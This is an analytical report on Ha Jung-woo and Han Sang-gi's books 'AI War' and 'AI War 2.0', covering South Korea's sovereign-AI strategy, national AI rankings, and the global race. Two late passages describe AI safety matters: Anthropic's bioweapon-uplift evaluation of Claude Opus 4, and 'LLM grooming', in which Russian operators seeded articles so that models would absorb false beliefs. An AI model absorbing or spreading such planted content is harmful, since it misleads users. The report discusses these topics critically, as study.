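# "AI War" by Ha Jung-woo and Han Sang-gi: its account of the global AI race and its strategy for South Korea

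## The authors, the two books and the setting

*AI War* (2023), by Ha Jung-woo and Han Sang-gi, is a popular Korean book about the international competition in artificial intelligence and South Korea's place in it. Published less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT, it is a long interview in which Han, who has worked on AI since the 1980s, questions Ha, then the head of AI research at the internet company Naver. On 30 June 2025 the two men published a sequel, *AI War 2.0*, about what the government should do. Two weeks earlier, President Lee Jae-myung had appointed Ha as the country's first senior presidential secretary for AI, which made him the official responsible for that work.

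### The authors

Ha was born in Busan in 1977 and took all three of his degrees in computer science at Seoul National University. In 2015 he joined Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search portal. According to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration*, he started at Naver Labs, led Clova AI Research for three years from 2017, and in October 2020 took over Naver AI Lab, which did the company's longer-term research. In 2021 Naver announced HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, from which ChatGPT descends. Ha led the work on its successor, HyperCLOVA X, according to his speaker biography in Stanford US-Asia Technology Management Center's *Toward Asia's AI Capital* (2025). By the time of the first book he was running the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, the group's cloud-computing company.

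He was also close to government well before he joined it. From 2022 to 2025 he chaired the AI and data division of the Digital Platform Government Committee, a presidential body for putting public services online, so he advised the conservative administration of Yoon Suk Yeol before he worked for its liberal successor. According to the title page of his April 2024 talk, *The Great Change Brought by Hyperscale AI and Our Response Strategy* (Ha, 2024, slides in Korean), he also led a task force on large AI models for the public sector, sat on a science ministry committee on strategic technologies, and ran the AI policy institute of a civic group of scientists. Asia Business Daily reported that he had more than 40 seminars and lectures in some months, and an industry source told the paper that he was the key figure in putting "sovereign AI" on the policy agenda.

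Ha had an obvious interest in arguing in 2023 that Korea needed large AI models of its own, because he was in charge of building one of the main candidates. He made the connection openly in his 2024 slides, which present sovereign AI first as a defence against cultural dependence on other countries and later as the way for Naver and its partners to expand abroad. This interest does not make his argument wrong, but his figures on Korea's standing come from a competitor in the race he is describing.

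Han, who is from an earlier generation, specialised in AI in the 1980s and lived through the "AI winter", when the field lost funding after its early promises failed. He heads a firm called TechFrontier. The publisher presents him as the incisive questioner lay readers need. His experience suits him to that role, but he co-wrote both books, and an independent journalist might have asked tougher questions about Naver.

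### The vocabulary

HyperCLOVA is an example of what the 2023 book calls 초거대 AI, literally "hyperscale AI". A plainer name is "large model", meaning an AI model trained with very large amounts of data and computing power. The usual measure of size is the number of parameters, the values inside the model that training adjusts. No fixed number makes a model large. On one chart, Ha placed HyperCLOVA (204 billion parameters) alongside GPT-3 (175 billion) and Google's PaLM (540 billion).

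The slides also use "foundation model" for the same thing, a name that comes from how companies train these systems. Ha compared the process to cooking. The first stage is pre-training, which he likened to making stock. The model learns to predict what comes next in a text by working through hundreds of billions or even trillions of words, and becomes a general-purpose model. The second stage is fine-tuning, the cooking proper, which uses a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of good examples from one field, such as finance, to turn the general model into a specialist. In the third stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the company puts the model into service, collects users' reactions and adjusts the model to favour the answers that people prefer.

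Pre-training, the first stage, is by far the most expensive, and everything else depends on it. A Korean bank can pay for fine-tuning, but very few companies anywhere can pay for pre-training at the frontier, so nearly everyone builds on someone else's pre-trained model. Much of the dispute over whether a country needs its own foundation model is about how much that matters.

All of these calculations run on AI chips. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for video games, and most of these come from the American company Nvidia. Training a model occupies thousands of them for weeks or months. Answering a user's request afterwards takes far less power, but requests come in continuously. A passage in *AI War* describes reliance on Nvidia as unavoidable for now, because supply is short and there is no real alternative, and identifies a lighter, cheaper chip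 that uses less power as the immediate task. Naver had already started looking for one, and the book has a section on Naver's chip project with Samsung Electronics. By 2024, Ha's slides showed Intel as the partner for training hardware and Samsung as the partner for the hardware that serves users.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. That is hard to test, and *AI War 2.0* offers a more practical definition: AI reaches the final stage of AGI when it can do the work of an entire organisation, with its many people of different abilities. The book credits this definition to OpenAI and calls it very clear, which overstates its clarity. The idea does come from OpenAI, as the top step of a five-level scale that became public in 2024. But the company's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans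 at most economically valuable work, and a system could plausibly meet that definition without being able to run a company. The organisational definition is the one to keep in mind when the sequel gives a date for AGI.

"Sovereign AI" is the term most closely tied to Ha, and the hardest of the five to define. At its simplest, it means a country's ability to build and run AI under its own control. In 2024, Ha gave the idea a cultural basis. His slides show a loop that begins when a model learns mostly from English-language data and picks up the assumptions in it. Users then see those assumptions repeatedly, as when a model writes "Sea of Japan" for the water that Koreans call the East Sea. What those users write has the same slant, and it becomes data for the next model. The loop is plausible, but the diagram doesn't show how strong the effect is or how far a foreign model with better Korean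 data would remove it.

By June 2025 Ha's emphasis had shifted towards industrial policy. According to Asia Business Daily's *Ha Jungwoo from Naver and Bae Kyunghoon from LG Take the Lead*, he held that Korea had to have its own models as a matter of strategic industry, though he did not dismiss foreign ones. In lectures around that time, summarised by The Korea Times (2025), he proposed that the state acquire AI chips and supply them to domestic firms, which would in return release Korean language models as open source for others to build on. A week before his appointment he wrote on Facebook that domestic effort alone would not be enough and that Korea should lead a coalition of middle powers worried about technological dependence.

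None of these versions requires Korea to make everything itself. The models would be Korean, but they could be trained on chips from Nvidia or Intel. Anyone who thinks sovereignty depends on controlling the hardware will consider this a weak form of it. Asia Business Daily reported the opposite concern, that too much attention to sovereign AI would crowd out other important work.

### The two books

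HanbitBiz published the first book on 17 July 2023, at 360 pages and 19,800 won, according to the bookshop listing and Asia Business Daily's *AI Battle Among Meta, Google, and Amazon... What About Korea?*. It has six chapters. The first covers the history of AI, the effect on Korean society of AlphaGo (the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016), AGI, and what the next ten years might bring. The second, on generative AI, discusses copyright, invented answers, leaks of confidential data and energy use, and ends with a list of dos and don'ts under Ha's name. The third goes industry by industry, from finance and medicine to fisheries, weapons and the law. Korea's national position and "AI sovereignty" don't come up until the fourth chapter, past the middle of the book. The fifth covers Naver's news service, voice recorder, automated care calls, cloud business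 and HyperCLOVA X. The last deals with risk, robots, how people should prepare, and books and films about AI.

*AI War 2.0* is slightly longer, at 380 pages, and its ISBN has the same publisher's prefix. It drops the first book's survey of industries and its chapter on Naver, whose name appears in none of the sequel's headings. One of the five chapters covers the technology, including AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and the limits of "open source" as a label for AI models. Another covers governments, with separate sections on the United States, Britain, Europe, China, the Gulf states, Singapore and Canada. The third is about the large technology companies, the fourth about risk and what AI may do to work and human relationships, and the fifth about Korean strategy, including data centres, defence and how to organise ministries. Judging by its contents, the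 first book seems to be a guide for business people and curious readers that includes a policy argument, while the sequel is almost entirely about policy.

The interview form makes it difficult to tell who holds which view. In the first book Han asks and Ha answers, but the extracts released by the publisher do not identify the speaker, and the newspapers that reprinted some of them did not add names. The speaker is usually easy to guess, but not always. One passage describes the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where geneticists agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA until they had guidelines, and ends with the question of whether AI developers are following the principles they already have. This could be Ha thinking aloud or Han introducing his next question. The sequel also has two authors and unlabelled extracts. This report therefore attributes a view to Ha or Han only where a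 source identifies the speaker, and otherwise to the book.

This account of both books is based on their contents lists, a dozen published extracts from the first and ten from the second, the publisher's descriptions, and press reports. The extracts and descriptions were machine-translated into English, so roughly that Meta's LLaMA became "Rama", so paraphrase is safer than quotation and no argument should depend on a single word. The publisher's descriptions should also be kept separate from the books' own claims, because the publisher, not Ha, calls him Korea's top AI expert and declares that the first book's warnings have come true.

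### Mid-2023 and mid-2025

The first book, published in July 2023, reflects the events of the preceding months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and Meta, Google and Amazon had responded with LLaMA, Bard and Bedrock. OpenAI had also just introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services, and several of the extracts treat these as a preview of how people would soon reach everything online. Naver did not launch HyperCLOVA X until August 2023, so the chapter on the company describes a product that readers could not yet try.

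In its description of *AI War*, the publisher calls generative AI a second chance for South Korea after twenty years, and says the alternative is to become a country that depends on others for its data. In the early 2000s, South Korea had some of the best broadband in the world and strong internet services of its own, including the portals Naver and Daum and the social network Cyworld. It then lost that lead, and Korean mobile apps came to depend on Apple's and Google's operating systems. The word "war" would have reminded Korean readers in 2023 of that loss.

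Two years later the field had changed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models, and anyone could download it. In February, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to two summits on AI safety. Donald Trump was back in the White House and had dropped much of his predecessor's caution about AI. Gulf states were arranging to get hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

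South Korea was in a political crisis during the same months. President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024 and was removed from office over it the following April. Lee Jae-myung won the election of 3 June 2025 after promising to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. His programme included 100 trillion won of AI investment and a national computing centre. On 15 June he gave Ha the new post. In August 2026 the presidential office named Ha standing vice chairman of the National AI Strategy Council (Kim Dong-won, *Ha Jung-woo: "Beyond the AI Top Three, an Irreplaceable Korea"*, ZDNet Korea, 2026).

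These dates indicate that *AI War 2.0* is mostly the advice of a Naver executive to whichever government would take it. In one passage the authors describe Claude 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025, as recent, so they were still working on the text in late May or later. Ha was still at Naver in late May. He was appointed only fifteen days before publication, which left time for a new cover and perhaps some late changes, but hardly for a new book. The publisher nevertheless sold the sequel as the work of the man designing Korea's AI policy and told buyers that each of his remarks pointed to where that policy was going.

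## The 2023 book: why Korea should have its own large models

*AI War* begins its case for a Korean large model with ChatGPT's plugins, which companies such as the travel site Expedia and the grocery service Instacart had built to connect their services to the chatbot. Ha and Han expected people to stop opening separate apps and instead ask an assistant to operate them. They thought the assistant would become the main gateway to everything else online, and that a company that relied only on its own channel would face an extremely high risk.

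Whoever owns the plugin system sees the data that passes through it, and "AI War" compares the system to a black hole for personal data. If an American company owns it, Koreans' data ends up abroad, and Korea would then depend on foreign firms for information about its own people. This is what Ha and Han mean by losing data sovereignty. They expect the world to divide completely into those who have large models and those who do not. They therefore argue that Korea has to build a competitive model of its own, with a strategy that covers industry and society as well as the technology.

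### The gateway and the data

The plugins themselves failed. OpenAI blocked new installations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing conversations on 9 April, according to a notice on its community forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had already said that plugins lacked "product market fit", meaning too few people wanted them in that form. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins* reported that he said this in an interview that OpenAI later asked the publisher to take down.

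The idea behind plugins came back. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) invited outside developers to put their apps in a directory inside the chatbot, where users can order groceries or search for an apartment. OpenAI was also testing ways to suggest apps based on the conversation. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now accepting ChatGPT app submissions from third-party devs* put the audience at more than 800 million people. In July 2026 OpenAI renamed the directory the Plugin Directory, according to *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?* by Timms (2026), whose company sells such connections. *AI War* was right about the direction but more than two years early.

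They seem to have overestimated how much power a company would gain by owning the assistant that serves as the gate. Timms describes an open standard, the Model Context Protocol, that lets a developer build one connection for both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, so customers can reach a shop through several assistants. Sellers of physical goods can also send customers from ChatGPT to their own websites to pay. App makers may receive some user data too, and OpenAI promises to tell users what kinds. But the assistant's owner still sees the request itself, so the worry about who collects the data remains.

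That worry does much less to justify a national model, because a country has other ways to protect data, such as privacy law. Italy's privacy regulator got OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about a month in the spring of 2023, before the book came out, and South Korea's regulator got the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app in February 2025. Privacy law applies to a foreign company whether or not the country has a model of its own. But Hong Dae-sik, a law professor at Sogang University, warned in July 2025 that new business models built on AI could leave the existing rules without force. A ban also becomes harder to carry out once offices and schools rely on a service. A good domestic alternative would make it easier, and that may be the best data-protection argument for a national model.

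A government can also require foreign companies to store data inside the country, but a foreign state can still obtain that data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, wherever the servers are.

Open models deal with the problem more directly. If a Korean hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer receives nothing. On 18 July 2023, one day after *AI War* went on sale, Meta released Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially for free. By 2025, models that anyone may download, change and pass on had become the second most common type of release among notable models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, the annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

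The developer of an open model can decide not to release the next version, and a country that has never trained a model can't easily continue the work. That is a reason to keep the skill of building large models, but it concerns supply, while *AI War* bases its argument on data. The government's reasoning has since moved towards supply too. A 2026 opinion article in Herald Business described the government's two aims as offering the world an alternative to American and Chinese models and keeping data that matters to national security from leaking abroad. That description leaves out the personal data of ordinary users, which was at the centre of the 2023 argument.

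"AI War" names OpenAI and Microsoft, Google, and Naver as the companies likely to own the main gate. A Korean gate would collect Koreans' data just as thoroughly as a foreign one. The data would be under Korean courts, which is a real gain for the state, but a user who dislikes having one company see every request would be no better off.

### Korea's rank, then and now

Ha and Han think Korea can build its own large models because it already has some. They rank the country between 6th and 10th in the world in AI overall, citing its 7th place in the 2022 Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news company. But they rank it 2nd or 3rd in large models. They say that only the United States, China, South Korea and Israel had such models, and that no industry had grown up around them in Israel.

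The overall ranking is sound. *Korea lags behind in AI* (The Korea Times, 2023) reported that Korea came 6th of 62 countries in the next Tortoise index. The scores are more informative than the rank, with the United States at 100 points, China at 61.5, Singapore at 49.7, Britain at 41.8 and Korea at 40.3. Below China the scores were close, so a small change could move a country several places without bringing it much nearer to the top.

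The claim about large models is partly wrong. *An Analysis on the Global Large-scale AI Model* (Bong, 2024), a report from South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, uses a database from the research group Epoch AI. It counts a model as large if training took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly the level of GPT-3. For 2020 to 2023, South Korea ranks third with 11 models, behind the United States with 64 and China with 42, and ahead of France with 6 and Britain with 5. But eight of the Korean models date from 2023, including HyperCLOVA X, which came out after the book. Up to the end of 2022, South Korea ranks fourth with 3 models, behind the United States with 23, China with 5 and Britain with 4. Canada had two, and France, Russia and Israel had one each.

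On that count, Korea was fourth when Ha and Han were preparing the book, and at least eight countries had a large model. Most of the British models probably came from DeepMind, which belongs to Google, and leaving these out restores Korea's third place. Even then, the claim that only four countries had large models is wrong.

Ha and Han also state that no country in Europe had its own language model. The clearest counter-example is *BLOOM* (2022), which has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. The BigScience Workshop, an international group of researchers, trained it on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. It is debatable whether an international project counts as France's own, but the German company Aleph Alpha was also selling its Luminous models by then. Ha and Han treat Britain as a partial exception, mentioning a government plan to spend £1 billion on computing for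 large models and a Labour think tank's reply that escaping dependence on the United States would take £11 billion. Europe has since closed part of the gap in numbers. Epoch AI's *Large scale models by country* counts 45 large models from the European Union and 42 from Britain, although the United States alone has produced more than half of the world's total.

Such counts are unreliable, as Korea's shows. The 2024 edition of Stanford's index recorded no Korean foundation models for 2023, against 109 from the United States, 8 from Britain and 4 from the United Arab Emirates, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford AI Index 2024 Report*. Bong found eight Korean models for the same year. The two lists used different criteria, and Bong points out that Epoch AI warns of missing models from countries that do not publish in English. The 2026 edition listed five notable Korean models for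 2025, behind the United States with 50 and China with 30. The science ministry then asked Stanford to check again, and in April 2026 the ministry announced that Korea's figure would rise to eight, including one model from Naver, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*.

Two recent rankings nevertheless put Korea higher than the 2023 book did. Tortoise, which has since bought the British newspaper The Observer, now publishes its index under that name. The latest edition that Taiwan News reports ranks Korea 5th of 93 countries. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings*, a broader comparison of national AI activity, had Korea 7th. A year later, Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* reported that Korea had placed 4th in Stanford's comparison with 17.24 points, behind the United States (78.60), China (36.95)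 and India (21.59).

In *AAII*, the Edaily reporter Kim (2026) wrote that the testing firm Artificial Analysis called Korea a clear third for models alone in August 2026. The best Korean model, Motif 3, came from a start-up and scored 47 points. Upstage's Solar Pro 4 had 42, SK Telecom's A.X K2 had 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 had 31. The article lists no score for Naver. Ha was pleased with the result and added that Korea ranked second, ahead of the United States, among models that anyone can download. According to the same article, Korean models are still far smaller than the leading American ones, with roughly 300 to 750 billion parameters compared with several trillion.

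The book's ranking of Korea as "2nd or 3rd" was generous in 2023 but is fair today. Korea's weaknesses are mostly in funding and talent. According to MLex (2026), the ministry conceded that Stanford's 2026 report found weak private investment in Korean AI and more AI specialists leaving the country than arriving.

### How to compete with companies that Korea cannot match

*AI War* calls a competitive Korean model absolutely necessary. A passage about mid-sized technology companies appears to contradict this. It concedes that competing on technology alone is no longer realistic, because it would mean fighting Adobe one-on-one in images, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google in language. Ha and Han expect the giants' platforms to absorb many of these companies' services, and advise the companies to sell themselves or supply components.

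Read that way, the two passages are compatible: most Korean firms should build on a large model, and one or a few should make it. But "AI War" attributes the mid-sized firms' difficulty to the giants being too far ahead, and that applies to Naver as well, since even the largest company in Seoul can be mid-sized compared with Google. Bong cites private AI investment of $67.2 billion in the United States in 2023 and $1.39 billion in South Korea.

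*AI War* answers, in part, that the state and domestic companies should act as a single team. The book accepts that Korea can't direct its industry as China does, but calls for more aggressive government support. No such team existed at the time. Bong found that each of the eleven Korean models came from one company working alone, and recommended that the country pool its resources. Public money and shared chips could narrow the gap in training costs, though the amounts above suggest they would narrow it only slightly.

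Cheaper chips are another part of the book's argument. Ha and Han expect hardware to drive the next decade of progress. They contrast how little energy the human body needs with the huge electricity use of large models, and they doubt that the tech giants can keep up their "kill or be killed" spending, as The Asia Business Daily translates it. If the giants had to slow down, an efficient Korean chip would matter more than a large budget. Ha and Han identified the right bottleneck, but the spending they called unsustainable has lasted at least three years longer. Stanford's 2026 report estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022 and that Nvidia still supplies over 60 per cent of it.

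*AI War* looks for customers in the Middle East, where relations with Washington were ambiguous and Chinese companies were keen to work on projects such as NEOM, Saudi Arabia's planned desert city. The book argues that Korea should offer what the United States and China would find difficult to provide. In 2024, Ha told MLex that Naver was promoting sovereign AI as a business model and had won contracts from countries worried about depending on the superpowers (*South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says*).

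The opening for Korean firms is narrower than it looks, however. A government worried enough about dependence to avoid American models may also want to avoid Korean ones. A state research institute in the United Arab Emirates had already released its own model, Falcon-40B, in May 2023. The region has not turned away from the superpowers either. A comparison of national strategies by ETRI, a South Korean state research institute, describes the Emirates as actively expanding cooperation with foreign companies while the United States and China both extend their AI abroad. Korean firms therefore face their strongest competitors in the region.

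The passage on the Middle East, with its appeal for government support, comes from the chapter on Naver, one of the book's six. Naver stood to gain at each point of the argument, since it was the Korean candidate to own the gate, had a large model to sell, was developing a chip with Samsung, and wanted contracts in the Gulf. Bong's count also indicates that Korea had real strength in the field. But Naver's position helps to explain why the book treats a national model as the answer to a data problem that cheaper measures could largely solve, because a company that sells large models has little reason to dwell on free ones. Even so, by early 2026, Herald Business reported, the government had eliminated Naver Cloud from the state contest to build a national model.

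### Industries and risks

In the chapter on industries, Ha and Han expect finance and medicine to create the most value eventually, because people want to be rich and to live long without illness. They see medicine as the harder case in Korea because it is partly a public service and established groups resist AI even when developers present it as an assistant. Judging by the contents list, they extend the theme of sovereignty even to farming and fishing, where they call AI essential for food sovereignty.

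"AI War" is unusually optimistic about AI in law. It argues that legal decisions rest on earlier cases and that language models are good at working from earlier texts. It adds that clients usually need a lawyer at a bad moment, can't follow the terminology and can't judge what the service is worth, so AI could open the market to them while threatening lawyers, prosecutors and judges. The point about clients is persuasive, but the argument from precedent fits Britain or the United States better than South Korea, whose courts work mainly from written codes. That argument also leaves out hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented facts fluently. In June 2023, a month before the book appeared, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm for submitting cases that ChatGPT had made up.

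Ha and Han discuss the causes of hallucination and its remedies in a separate section, and they consider energy use equally important. Both are problems for a company that has to run a model every day, which fits the book's practical outlook. The energy problem has grown since the book came out. Stanford's 2026 report puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York state uses at its peak.

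"AI War" discusses the larger question of AI's danger through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which in March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Ha and Han ask in the section's title whether anyone would really stop. They compare the proposed pause with the 1975 meeting of geneticists at Asilomar, after which the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines, and they add that nobody yet knows whether AI is as dangerous as recombinant DNA. In 2017 AI researchers met at the same place and agreed on 23 principles, and Ha and Han suggest checking whether developers are following these and existing privacy law.

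That request is reasonable, but the comparison with genetic research weakens the case for it. The National Institutes of Health paid for much of that research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules. Nobody had comparable power over AI developers in 2023. Companies built or helped build 134 of the 144 large models in Bong's count, mostly with private money. The 2017 principles were voluntary, and one asks developers to cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. Because the book urges Korea to join an AI war, it needed to explain how the country could do so while following that principle.

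## The 2025 sequel: the race between states and a strategy for Korea

In 2023 Ha and Han wanted a Korean large model mainly to keep Koreans' data in Korea. In *AI War 2.0* their main concern is national power, and the rivals are states more than companies. The publisher quotes Ha as saying that if AGI arrives within three to five years, a country that secures it on its own will have more power and influence than a state with nuclear weapons. Much of the book's urgency depends on this claim. Counting from the publication date, three to five years means between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

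### AGI and the nuclear comparison

The date depends on what counts as AGI. The sequel's organisational test, on page 66, is stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses an even looser phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans".

Even the five-level scale behind the test is ambiguous. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) presented the five as levels of AGI, and Ha and Han read them the same way. But Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that the list never uses the term AGI, and asked whether it belonged at level 4, level 5 or beyond. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI considered the scale a work in progress and might change it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, argues that the upper levels already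 describe superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Ha and Han chose the most demanding of OpenAI's descriptions, which makes their date bolder than it looks.

The comparison with nuclear weapons needs more support than the date does. Nuclear weapons give a state unusual power because other states find them hard to get. Enrichment plants are large and difficult to hide, nobody sells finished warheads, and nearly every country has signed a treaty that forbids most of them to build any. AGI would have a similar effect only if other countries could not copy it, buy it or get access to it from its owner until the owner had turned its lead into military or economic strength.

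Rivals have copied leading AI models quickly so far. DeepSeek's R1 appeared about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and anyone could download it. Buying access is also normal, since the leading laboratories make their money by selling it. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* rejects a future in which a few companies, governments or individuals hold the power. But The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* notes that the company's chief executive promises people access to AGI without offering a choice of competing suppliers.

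Ha has a better case here, because a company's promise does not bind its government. In July 2026 he predicted that countries would keep controlling AI exports as they do weapons, according to Edaily's *Former AI Secretary Ha Jung-woo: "Powerful AI Is an Export Asset"* (2026). A lead of a few months might also be enough if AGI could speed up AI research, because the leader would pull further ahead while the others were still copying. The comparison depends mainly on whether that would happen, and the history of nuclear weapons can't settle it.

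Even if the comparison is sound, it is mainly a reason for the United States or China to race, because Korea would have to beat both of them to be the only country with AGI. A weaker claim, like the one reported in *Lawyer Kang Min-koo Publishes "AI, Asking the Way"* (Jeong, 2026), suits Korea better. Kang, a former senior judge, thinks the United States could cut off the supply of AI at any time and for any reason, so Korea needs at least a minimum capability of its own. That argument doesn't depend on a date for AGI. Korea would also need to do much less, since a country can protect itself against a cut-off with models somewhat worse than the best.

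### The other players

Ha and Han argue that every American administration from Obama to Trump has wanted the United States to lead in AI, and that the presidents differ only in how much caution and regulation they accept (p. 81). The record mostly supports this. According to *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States formally made AI a national security asset under Biden in 2024. Trump repealed Biden's order on safe AI the next year and lowered regulatory barriers at home, but he kept export controls to limit adversaries' access to advanced AI.

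But for an ally that buys American chips, such as South Korea, the details of US export controls matter more than their aim. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced a new export control policy for AI, but within months the government had repealed it and was looking for a replacement. CSIS warned that American controls could disrupt Korea's supply of high-performance chips.

Ha and Han see central control as China's advantage (p. 113). The Chinese government can quickly decide how to use data, what to regulate and where to put national resources. They think it is probably the only government in the world that can look into companies' data whenever it likes. They doubt that other countries could follow, and they consider even a forceful Trump administration less efficient. China also spreads its influence by giving models away, a strategy they call an AI Silk Road.

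The two halves of this account do not fit together very well. Central control may explain fast construction and permits, but the best-known Chinese open models came from DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and from Alibaba, a listed company. The Silk Road also counts against the nuclear comparison. If China gains influence by letting the world download its models, then at least some of the power in AI comes from sharing the technology, whereas no nuclear state has gained influence by giving away warheads.

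The book uses the smaller players mainly as examples for Korea. The section on Europe covers topics from Mistral, the French developer of language models, to "gigafactories", very large publicly supported data centres, and the publisher's summary mentions a European investment plan of 300 trillion won. The book presents the Gulf as the next battleground, where the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are buying chips to enter the race. Singapore has the most pointed heading, about strengths that Korea lacks, and Canada serves as a lesson in AI policy for a multicultural society. These countries differ widely, but none of them can outspend the United States. The book closes with a section on securing technological sovereignty through international cooperation, which is a more realistic aim for Korea than acquiring AGI alone.

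Ha and Han also change their view of OpenAI, which they named in 2023 as a likely owner of the main gateway to other services. On page 175 of the sequel, they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have no platform of their own, so their agents must build or buy every connection, while the big cloud companies can use services they already run. This was a fair description of mid-2025, but the directory of outside apps that OpenAI opened later that year makes the 2023 view look closer to the truth.

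### The sequel on safety

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. CSIS describes this as a shift in focus from general safety to national threats such as AI-driven cyberattacks, crime and biological weapons. Ha and Han treat the change as part of a wider turn away from safety. In a heading in their second chapter, they describe that month's Paris summit as choosing faster competition over safety. CSIS links the American and British refusal to sign the summit's declaration to DeepSeek's success a few weeks earlier and to a wish to counter China.

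Ha and Han's most concrete example of danger is Claude 4 (p. 168), which they get partly wrong. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes ASL-3 as a set of safeguards that make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and harder to steal, but Ha and Han describe it as a powerful and highly dangerous type of AI. They also write that Claude Opus 4 improved the expected quality of the result by a factor of 2.53 in a real-world scenario of acquiring a biological weapon.

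The figure is genuine, but it comes from a paper planning exercise. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25 per cent on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, which gives the factor of 2.53. Every participant ran into critical failures.

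Anthropic had decided beforehand that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but too close to rule out the danger, so the company turned on the safeguards as a precaution. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the model for three days. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, along with errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

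Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, criticised the test itself. Anthropic had published neither the grading scheme nor the reasoning behind its thresholds, and five times the internet group's score would be 125 per cent. They concluded that tests of this kind are not strong evidence that chatbots enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions. Ha and Han wrote that the company had found a danger, when it had only been unable to rule one out. Their suggestion that governments or international bodies may have to take over such decisions still holds, because a company that sets its own thresholds can also change them.

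Open models are a harder problem for Ha and Han. In one section they ask who will manage the risks of open-source AI that nobody can control. It's a good question, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Yet in 2025 Ha proposed that the state supply chips to Korean firms in return for open models, which would produce the kind of model he and Han worry about. The risk is small while Korean models trail the best, but it grows as the policy succeeds. A sensible version of the policy would set a level of ability above which firms keep their models closed.

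The book is more convincing about how little "open" means. Ha and Han explain on page 38 that companies usually release only the finished model, and perhaps some code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, doesn't accept this as open source. Ha and Han think that executives who assume they can easily build something with such a model are mistaken.

Ha and Han describe on page 258 how Russian operators put millions of articles favourable to Russia online so that AI models would learn from them, a practice known as LLM grooming. They conclude that AI trained on vast amounts of text may not share common human values, but this is a different problem, because the Russian articles are meant to plant false beliefs about facts. A Korean model trained on the open web would take in the same articles, so the remedy is to select training data carefully, whoever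 builds the model.

They also expect some people to become dependent on AI, as others have on games and social media. On page 283 they mention teenagers who avoid human relationships because of AI or feel more comfortable in a romance with it. A domestic product would be no safer here either, and a company competing for users has a reason to make its chatbot hard to leave.

All of this is hard to reconcile with a race for AGI. In its charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does. Whether or not the promise is worth much, OpenAI at least acknowledges the conflict. The nuclear comparison encourages governments to keep racing, because no state would willingly pause if coming second meant facing something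 stronger than a nuclear power.

Korea may be able to justify building its own models, because it is far enough behind the leaders to add little to the speed of the race, and a country that can build models is better able to test other people's. CSIS makes the related argument that Korea needs a certain level of AI capability to remain a useful security partner. But this reasoning would make testing a high priority, and Korea's AI safety institute had only 14 staff in mid-2025. None of the proposals highlighted in Korea Economic Daily's *AI Chief Secretary Ha Jung-woo stresses in his book* would enlarge it.

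### What holds Korea back

The last chapter's diagnosis starts with research. Korea ranks third in the world for the number of computer vision papers (p. 305). In language processing and machine learning, it was outside the top ten a few years ago and has recently risen into the top seven. Few of these papers affect industry or attract attention abroad. Ha and Han blame this partly on reputation, since people everywhere read what Google or OpenAI publishes, and partly on Korean teams, who do too little to promote their results or release them as open source. Reputation seems the weaker explanation, because DeepSeek was little known outside the field until it released a very good model that anyone could use.

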